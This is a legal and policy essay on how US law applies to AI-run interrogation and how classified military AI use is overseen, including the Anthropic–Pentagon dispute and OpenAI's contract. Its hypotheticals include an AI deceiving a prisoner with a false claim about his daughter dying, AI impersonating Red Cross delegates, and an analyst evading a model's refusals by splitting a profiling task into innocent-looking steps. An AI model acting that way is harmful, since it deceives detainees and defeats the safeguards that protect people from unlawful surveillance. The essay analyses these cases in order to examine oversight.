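The evidence on persuasion is stronger, although it doesn't come from detainees either. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI moved their ratings 4.6 points further than elite debaters who had been paid to prepare. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective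 as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had extra coaching.

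These volunteers were discussing public policy or charity and could stop whenever they liked. An interrogator wants true information that a prisoner may have strong reasons to hide. A very persuasive system might instead get a frightened prisoner to agree with a false suggestion. Still, the study gives reason to doubt that an interrogation technique is as mild when software applies it as when a person does.

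### Does the manual regulate the technique or the interrogator?

Under the Army Field Manual, interrogators may use only the nineteen listed techniques, and only "personnel trained and certified in the interrogation methodology" may interrogate. Software is not personnel, so a chatbot that questioned a prisoner by itself would break the second rule even if it used only the listed techniques.

An agency could reply that a certified interrogator was running the session and the chatbot was his tool. That argument works if he reads and approves each question before the prisoner sees it, but it is weak if he only watches while the software chooses what to ask. The manual requires an interrogator who brings in a technical expert to be present throughout and remain in charge, and it would be odd to give software more freedom than a human expert. The interrogator must also stop at once if he believes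 a technique is unlawful, which is hard to do if the software uses it before he can review it.

The CIA might have a better argument. Section 1045 of the 2015 law requires every agency to follow the conditions the manual sets for each technique. A CIA lawyer could say that certification is an Army staffing rule, not a condition of any technique, because the manual ties it to Army job categories. But the Army left much of the safety of its techniques to the interrogator's judgment. For example, it tells supervisors to consider an interrogator's experience before letting him attack a prisoner's pride, because the approach can become degrading. That makes training look more like a condition of the technique than a staffing rule.

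The list does much less to limit how intensely an interrogator uses a technique. In the "repetition" approach, the interrogator repeats each question and answer until the prisoner answers fully out of boredom. The U.S. Army noted in 2006 that a tape recorder had proven effective for this, so a machine could already do part of the interrogator's work. In "rapid fire", interrogators interrupt with new questions before the prisoner can finish, then confront him with his contradictions. AI could use either approach for hours and compare every answer with a complete transcript.

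Both approaches would still be on the list. At some point the treatment might become cruel enough to violate the 2005 ban, but the prisoner's lawyer would then be arguing about what "shocks the conscience", and the list was meant to avoid that uncertainty.

### A synthetic Red Cross delegate

An AI posing as a friendly Red Cross delegate video-calls a prisoner and offers to carry a message to his family. The agency holding him reads the message.

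The Army's interrogation manual lets interrogators pose as someone else to build rapport, but not as Red Cross staff, medical personnel, clergy, journalists or members of Congress. The Army adds that impersonating the Red Cross violates US treaty obligations.

The manual doesn't allow software to pose as a delegate, even if the rule against doing so is read literally to cover only "the collector", meaning the interrogator. If the software's disguise isn't the interrogator's, the manual's permission for disguises doesn't cover it either, and nothing else on the list allows a fake delegate.

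The FBI doesn't have to follow the list, but the treaty obligation would still apply to it. The practical harm would also be the same, because prisoners who had heard about the trick would have reason to distrust the real delegates who are legally allowed to visit them.

### The cloned voice of a relative

The answer is less clear if the agency clones the voice of the prisoner's mother and has her telephone him.

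The answer depends first on what she tells him. If she cries that soldiers have come to the house and will hurt her unless he talks, the call is a threat. The manual bans threats, and the federal torture statute covers severe mental suffering caused by a threat of imminent death or severe pain to another person.

She might instead say only that the family is well, that they miss him, and that he should answer the questions so he can come home. The manual provides some support for allowing this. It does not include relatives among the people an interrogator may not impersonate. It also permits an approach called "emotional love," in which the interrogator uses a prisoner's feelings for his family, for example by suggesting that he will see them sooner if he cooperates.

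But that approach involves an interrogator talking about the family, not pretending to be a member of it. The Army has a separate entry for another kind of impersonation, called False Flag, in which an interrogator pretends to come from another country. He must name the country in his plan, consult a lawyer and get a colonel's approval for each use. If the Army requires these checks for posing as a foreign official, it is hard to believe that it allowed interrogators to pose as a man's mother without mentioning it.

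The manual also requires interrogators to deliver any incentive they promise. If they offered the prisoner a call with his mother in return for answers, a fake call would break that promise.

When interrogators doubt whether a method is allowed, the Army tells them to ask whether they would think a fellow soldier had been abused if an enemy did the same thing to him, and whether the conduct could break a law or regulation. If the answer to either question is yes, they may not use the method. Many soldiers would probably consider the fake call abuse, though some might see it as a cruel but legitimate trick.

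The manual is better read as forbidding even the gentle version, but a government lawyer could reasonably disagree. General law gives that position some support because it often tolerates deception. In *Frazier v. Cupp* (1969), the Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to use a confession even though police had falsely told the suspect that his cousin had confessed. The Army could settle the question by adding relatives to the list of forbidden impersonations.

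### Questioning people who are not in custody

The U.S. Army defines interrogation as questioning someone "in the custody of the forces conducting the questioning". It uses "debriefing" for questioning a cooperative person, usually someone who isn't in custody. Elicitation is getting information from someone who doesn't know the purpose of the conversation.

An AI that befriends a militant online and draws out the names of his associates would be practicing elicitation. The manual describes how a human does this, starting with shared interests such as sports and moving gradually to the real subject, sometimes over months. The questioner can flatter the target or challenge his statements to provoke a fuller answer. Section 1045 protects people in US custody or control, so it wouldn't limit what the AI told a militant at home in another country, even if it posed as his cousin.

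Software could keep up thousands of such friendships at once, far more than the few a human can manage. A military unit would generally still have to use trained collectors, because the manual reserves these operations for them. The CIA would not have to, because section 1045 doesn't apply here. General law would still apply, including surveillance law and, for a person in the United States, the Constitution.

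Whether the manual's limits apply depends more on who holds the prisoner than on where the AI runs. If a prisoner in U.S. custody thinks he is exchanging messages with a man in the next cell, but is really writing to an AI on a server in Virginia, the limits apply because the manual's definition of interrogation covers indirect as well as direct questioning. They would not apply if a foreign service held him and ran the same software on its own behalf, even if the CIA had supplied it.

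### Two laws on machine lie detection

The manual allows polygraphs and voice-stress analysers. The Army also looked forward to devices that could measure a prisoner's breathing, heartbeat, perspiration and eye movement from a distance, but it set no minimum accuracy for any of them.

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 is much stricter, but it protects workers, not detainees. It bars most private employers from asking staff or job applicants to take a lie-detector test and from punishing them for refusing. Its definition of a lie detector includes "any other similar device" used to form an opinion about a person's honesty. That could well cover AI, though a company might argue that software alone isn't a device.

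Congress explicitly exempted federal, state and local governments as employers. It also let the federal government test some contractors' staff who work for agencies such as the CIA and the NSA. Removing these exemptions wouldn't help a detainee, because he isn't an employee or job applicant, so American law gives a shop assistant more protection than a prisoner from machines used to judge honesty.

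The EU's AI Act covers AI used in police questioning. It treats AI that police or migration officials use "as polygraphs or similar tools" as high-risk, so these systems will need testing, documentation and human oversight once the postponed duties take effect. The Act also bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in schools, with exceptions for medical and safety uses, but that ban doesn't extend to police questioning.

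The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. A model that analyzed only a transcript would fall outside that definition, but it could still count as a tool similar to a polygraph if the police used it to judge a suspect's honesty. The Act would not apply to an intelligence service using the same model solely for national security.

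### Does the torture convention need a new protocol?

McAllister (2017), in *Stranger Than Science Fiction*, called for an additional protocol to the UN Convention Against Torture on AI interrogation. She warned that autonomous robots were likely to significantly affect the scope of the existing bans on torture and cruel treatment.

One difficulty is intent. The UN Convention against Torture defines torture as severe pain or suffering intentionally inflicted for a purpose such as getting information, with an official's involvement. An agency might instruct an AI only to get answers, and the AI might find that a prisoner talks when it falsely tells him his daughter is dying. No official chose that lie, and the operator could say he didn't know about it. That could be a good defence under the American torture statute, which requires specific intent.

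The objection to a protocol is that the existing bans already cover any tool. The convention applies when an official instigates torture, consents to it or acquiesces in it, so an official who saw what the AI was doing and let it continue could be responsible. The ban on cruelty in the U.S. Code provides that "No individual" in US custody "shall be subject to" such treatment, without specifying who or what must carry it out. In a 2020 report, Nils Melzer, then the UN's special rapporteur on torture, similarly treated torture by digital means as something the existing definition could cover.

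The objection is convincing about what the law forbids but less so about whom a court could punish. A protocol could help by making officials answerable for an interrogation system they failed to supervise. But it would bind only the countries that ratified it, and the United States might not be one of them.

In 2017, Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed a broader remedy that included a human right to mental privacy. They were concerned mainly with technology that reads the brain, so this right might not protect a detainee when a machine judges their voice or typed answers.

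The Army could act sooner by revising its manual to require a certified interrogator to approve every message an AI sends to a prisoner. Section 1045 would make the change binding on the CIA too, without a new treaty or statute.

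## Who can detect and stop a breach in classified uses of AI?

Suppose a few hundred people protest lawfully against a war outside an Army base. An Army intelligence analyst collects their public posts, adds phone-location records that the Army bought from a data broker, and loads everything into a language model on a classified network. He asks the model to identify the organizers, map their friends and rank everyone by how likely they are to protest again. He has no evidence that anyone plans violence, but he files the work under "force protection", the military's term for protecting its people and bases.

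He would probably be breaking the law. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally bars agencies from keeping records of how citizens and permanent residents exercise their First Amendment rights. The rule has an exception for authorized law-enforcement work, but agencies can't exempt their secret files from it. The Defense Department's intelligence procedures also forbid collecting information about Americans solely to monitor protected speech or protest.

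### Who would know?

The analyst's colleagues would probably know about a breach first. Defense Department rules require intelligence staff to report "questionable intelligence activity", meaning anything that may break the law or an executive order. But colleagues may accept "force protection" as a good reason for the ranking, and the supervisor who receives the report may have asked for the ranking.

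The military has monitored protesters before, and the public learned of it from leaks. In January 1970, Christopher Pyle, a former Army intelligence captain, revealed in a magazine article that the Army had about a thousand plainclothes agents watching political activity. In December 2005, NBC News reported on a leaked Pentagon database called TALON, which listed peaceful antiwar meetings as possible threats. The Pentagon closed the database in 2007.

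A more recent case came to light through records, without a leak. Federal law required the FBI to keep the search terms its staff used to look for Americans in certain foreign-intelligence intercepts. Justice Department reviewers found that the bureau had searched for 133 people arrested during the protests and unrest of mid-2020, and they reported this to the surveillance court. The public found out almost three years after the unrest, in May 2023, when the government released the court's opinion.

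The Army analyst is searching purchased data, so that rule about search terms doesn't cover him. Someone would have to go looking.

| Overseer | Could it see his prompts? | Could it stop him? | Could it punish him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department inspector general | Yes, unless the Secretary halts the inquiry | No | No, but it can refer crimes to prosecutors |
| Intelligence committees | If they ask and the department complies | Only through legislation or funding | No |
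| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Only if the work concerns terrorism | No | No |
| Surveillance court | Only if he used data collected under FISA | Only in that case | Rarely |
| Government Accountability Office | Unlikely for intelligence work | No | No |
| Whistleblower | If the job gives access | No | No |

**Inspectors general.** The Defense Department's inspector general has the strongest right to examine classified uses of AI, because the law gives the office access to the department's records, including classified ones. The Secretary of Defense may halt an inquiry into intelligence matters to protect national security, but Congress must be notified. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general, including the Defense Department's, Robert Storch. In September, a federal judge ruled that Trump had broken a law requiring thirty days' notice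 to Congress and a detailed reason, but she did not reinstate them. Any successor therefore has reason to doubt that the law would protect them if their report embarrassed the President.

**Whistleblowers.** An intelligence employee who distrusts the chain of command can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has fourteen days to decide whether it seems credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. But a complaint filed in May 2025 about Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, did not reach congressional leaders until February 2026. Her office denied obstructing it. The law forbids reprisals against intelligence employees who use this procedure, but they generally can't sue and have to ask another official for a remedy. Giving classified prompts to a reporter could be a crime.

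**The House and Senate intelligence committees** can subpoena documents, and agencies must keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. One analyst's prompts would rarely come up in a briefing, so a committee would need a tip. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, which may bring more investigations of the administration. But contractors hold some of the evidence. Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities 'Have Been Entirely Opaque,' Judge Says* reports that in November 2026 Trump directed contractors to notify the White House about congressional requests for information and to work with it on those requests. If a committee asked a software company about the Army's model, the White House could learn of the inquiry before the committee had an answer.

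The **Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board** is an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes and has access to classified records. It could examine the profiling if the Army justified it as protection against terrorists. But Trump dismissed the board's three Democratic members in January 2025, leaving one Republican. A judge ruled in May 2025 that he could not dismiss two of them, but an appeals court put that ruling on hold. The board can't open a new review without a quorum of three members.

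**The surveillance court.** The court created by FISA has eleven judges, and a single judge can rule on an application, so vacancies are much less of a problem. The court can refuse surveillance or attach conditions to it. After the FBI's improper searches, the bureau required a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. But the court sees only what the government brings to it under FISA, and the Army doesn't need its permission to buy location data. The court would become involved if the analyst also loaded intercepted messages into the model.

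**The Government Accountability Office**, Congress's audit agency, can examine most federal spending and has staff with security clearances. But it can't sue for records of activities that the President has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, and intelligence agencies have often resisted its audits. Gene Dodaro's fifteen-year term as its head ended in December 2025, and Orice Williams Brown became acting head. The office is better suited to finding out whether the Army keeps any logs of its AI use than to catching a breach by one analyst.

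### Who could stop the profiling or punish the analyst?

If an analyst breaches the limits on a classified use of AI, only his own superiors can stop him the same day. A commander can close his account, and the Secretary of Defense can shut down the project. Congress can cut off the project's funding, but that usually takes months and the President can veto the bill.

The protesters would have trouble getting a court to intervene even if they found out. After Pyle's article, some of the Army's targets sued, arguing that the surveillance discouraged people from speaking. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court held by five to four that the targets had to show a specific harm they had suffered or were about to suffer, and that the programme's existence was not enough. A protester whom the model ranked highly, but whom the Army left alone, might fail that test. The Privacy Act allows suits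 over unlawful records, but to get damages a protester has to prove an intentional or wilful violation and an actual loss. The government could also claim the state secrets privilege.

The analyst might lose his clearance or his job and, if he is a soldier, could be charged with dereliction of duty. Ordinary criminal charges are less likely. FISA's criminal penalties cover unlawful electronic surveillance, which probably does not include running a model on purchased records. The Privacy Act's criminal penalties mostly concern disclosing files or keeping secret filing systems. If an Army lawyer had approved the work, the analyst would also have a good argument that he acted in good faith.

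### Records that would prove it

An investigator would need to know what the analyst asked, what the model answered, and who approved the work.

| Record | What it would show | Do public rules require it for classified AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | That he asked about protesters, and how the model ranked them | Security logs, yes; no AI rule requires the full text |
| Model version and settings | Which model he used, with which instructions and filters | System inventories, yes, but they need not list the AI |
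| Approvals | Who knew, and what reason they gave | For some kinds of collection; no specific rule for AI profiling |
| Incident reports | When officials learned of the breach and what they did | Yes, for questionable intelligence activity; no general rule for AI failures |

Agencies already log activity on classified networks, mainly to catch hackers, spies and leakers. A log might show that the analyst opened a file and used the model at 10:14, but that proves little unless the log also records what he typed. It should record the model's output too, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. An investigator who repeated the request a year later might get a different ranking or a refusal.

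The model may also no longer exist by the time someone wants to check it. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained in Anthropic's suit against the Pentagon that nobody can update the company's Claude models like ordinary software (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one. Unless the Army keeps the old model or detailed test results, nobody can check how the old model would have behaved.

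The same ruling mentions that Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national-security customers, has a monitor that gives prompts a risk score. Anthropic can't see the scores, but an inspector general could ask the department for the highest ones to help detect a breach. A prompt about protesters might not score highly, though, and the ruling does not say how long anyone keeps the scores.

The policy due to replace the 2024 framework for national security systems may require detailed logs, but no public version appeared to exist by December. The pending defence bills would add some reporting duties. A full log of searches about protesters would itself contain information about those protesters, so agencies would have to restrict who can read it.

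A promise to keep records is also weaker than an order. In a separate dispute over a Pentagon initiative called Project Meridian, Judge Amy Berman Jackson ordered the department to preserve internal emails and other materials, even though it had already promised to. Defense Daily reported that she thought this promise relied on trust without any verification.

### What a supplier can see

On a classified network, the company that makes the model may know less about how it is used than a junior analyst does. This limits the company's value as an extra check, even though it knows the software and doesn't answer to the Army. Anthropic gives its model to the Defense Department or a contractor, which then runs it. Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic can't view the department's prompts or access, alter or shut down the model after that. Its usage policy for the department was "a purely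 contractual limit" that the company had no technical means of enforcing.

Governments have good reasons to want this arrangement. Prompts can reveal an agency's targets and what it doesn't know about them, and foreign spies would target a supplier that could read those prompts. Governments outside the United States want it too. When Poland bought the targeting software Maven in November 2026, its defence minister said that all the servers and data would stay with the Polish armed forces, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*.

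Anthropic can still train Claude before delivery to refuse certain requests, which doesn't require anyone at the company to see the prompt. But the analyst could split his task into innocent-looking steps, first grouping accounts by topic and then matching them to phones. Claude also can't easily tell a protest organizer from a foreign agent if the analyst describes both as threats.

### The two limits Anthropic kept

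The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's policy for the department was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. It allowed foreign-intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while those limits were in place.

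In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform, officials told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that similar wording be added to every department contract for AI services.

Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, gave different reasons for the two limits in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might eventually prove vital but that current AI was not reliable enough to run them. He objected to mass domestic surveillance because, he wrote, the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. An agreement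 to follow the law would therefore prohibit what the Army analyst did with purchased data only where he broke a narrower rule, such as one in the Privacy Act.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers would never have a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the limits. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security, while the second treated its model as essential.

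Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal letter that reached the company on 4 March was narrower. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. That morning, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official leading the talks, had emailed Amodei about the draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here."

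### Two courts, two laws

The Pentagon relied on two statutes, section 3252 of the defence code and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system.

Judge Lin ruled on the first designation on 27 August 2026. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The designation also broke section 3252, which gave Hegseth no power to order other companies to boycott Anthropic. The official justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated three days after Hegseth announced the designation. In March, Michael had told the court that Anthropic might shut off Claude during a military operation.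 A week later he dropped that claim and wrote about the risk of future updates. Lin left the department free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit, which heard the challenge under the 2018 Act, was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court refused on 8 April to suspend the designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges' interference in wartime military procurement. Employees of OpenAI and Google, former service secretaries and 149 former judges were among those who filed or joined briefs supporting Anthropic.

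On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorized. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority did not doubt the company's good intentions but said the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The government had by then abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could, in theory, supply updates.

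Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor's open enforcement of its restrictions was not the kind of risk the law was meant to address (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Her reading seems better suited to a law about supply-chain security, since a buyer can refuse terms it knows about but not hidden sabotage. The majority treated such restrictions as evidence of risk. That reading is more worrying for suppliers' role as a check, because training a model to refuse is one of the few controls that work when a company can't see its customer's prompts.

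The two rulings are compatible because they concern different statutes. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using it in their work for the department, but it cannot enforce Hegseth's wider boycott. The D.C. ruling does not bar Anthropic from other agencies. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction.

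### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) prints parts of the contract, which allows use for "all lawful purposes". The company also said that nobody could use its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, the two uses on which Anthropic had refused to yield.

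The difference was mainly in how the contract expressed those limits. Anthropic wanted bans that applied even to uses the law allowed. OpenAI's original wording mostly referred to existing law, for example by barring "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities". A lawyer could read that as permitting any monitoring that is legal.

After criticism, OpenAI published stronger wording on 2 March. It says the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", and it covers tracking with commercially purchased data. On a plain reading, the Army analyst would breach it. But the sentence opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", so the department could argue that the clause bans only surveillance that is already illegal. It could also argue that the analyst intended to protect a base. The revised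 agreement was reportedly still unsigned on 3 March (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns*, 2026).

OpenAI says the department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. The published clauses don't include that promise, and it might not cover the analyst, who works for an Army unit. OpenAI says its contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen its limits. But the published text specifies a version only for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. It identifies FISA and the National Security Act by the years Congress passed them, so it's unclear whether later amendments would count.

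OpenAI has better means of detecting a breach than Anthropic had. It runs the model in a cloud service, controls the safety software and can update classifiers, which are programs that flag suspicious requests. It also planned to have security-cleared engineers and safety researchers work with the government. A classifier might flag the request to rank protesters, and a cleared engineer might then ask about it.

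That engineer could not make the answer public if it was classified. He could go to an inspector general, and the company could end the contract, which is the remedy OpenAI names for a violation. Ending it might be expensive, as Anthropic's experience suggests. OpenAI's control over its safety software may also conflict with NSPM-11's rule against companies altering or disabling AI systems without government approval. Whether they conflict may depend on whether blocking one analyst's request counts as altering the system.

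### Should a company set the limits?

Hegseth objected that technology executives, unlike elected leaders, don't answer to voters for military decisions. A company can also change its rules when its owners or commercial interests change. If every supplier wrote its own rules, a commander would have to remember which lawful orders each model allowed. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for a think tank allied with Trump, argued that Judge Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty this creates for military operations.

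The Pentagon's best evidence was Anthropic's offer to allow exceptions. Michael said that in December 2025 the company's leaders told him the department would have to call them in real time to get one. No military should need to telephone a supplier during an attack, but that objection applies much more to case-by-case approval than to a fixed limit that both sides accept in advance. Anthropic denied wanting any role in operational decisions, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

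The case for a contractual limit is strongest where Congress has not legislated. The Senate bills would restrict AI profiling with purchased data, but none had become law by November 2026. Until Congress acts, a ban in a contract may be the only rule specifically against such profiling. The government can decline the terms and buy elsewhere, so the ban doesn't override an elected government's policy.

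The ease of buying elsewhere also makes such limits fragile. The Pentagon reached a deal with OpenAI within hours of losing patience with Anthropic, and OpenAI's terms might have been even weaker if its first version had not drawn public criticism. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, welcomed the revised language but wrote, in remarks reported by TechRadar, that "the world should not have to rely on trust in AI labs". The protesters outside the base couldn't count on the contract to protect them either. They are not parties to it, so they probably couldn't sue to enforce it, and OpenAI and the Pentagon could agree to change the surveillance clause without telling them.
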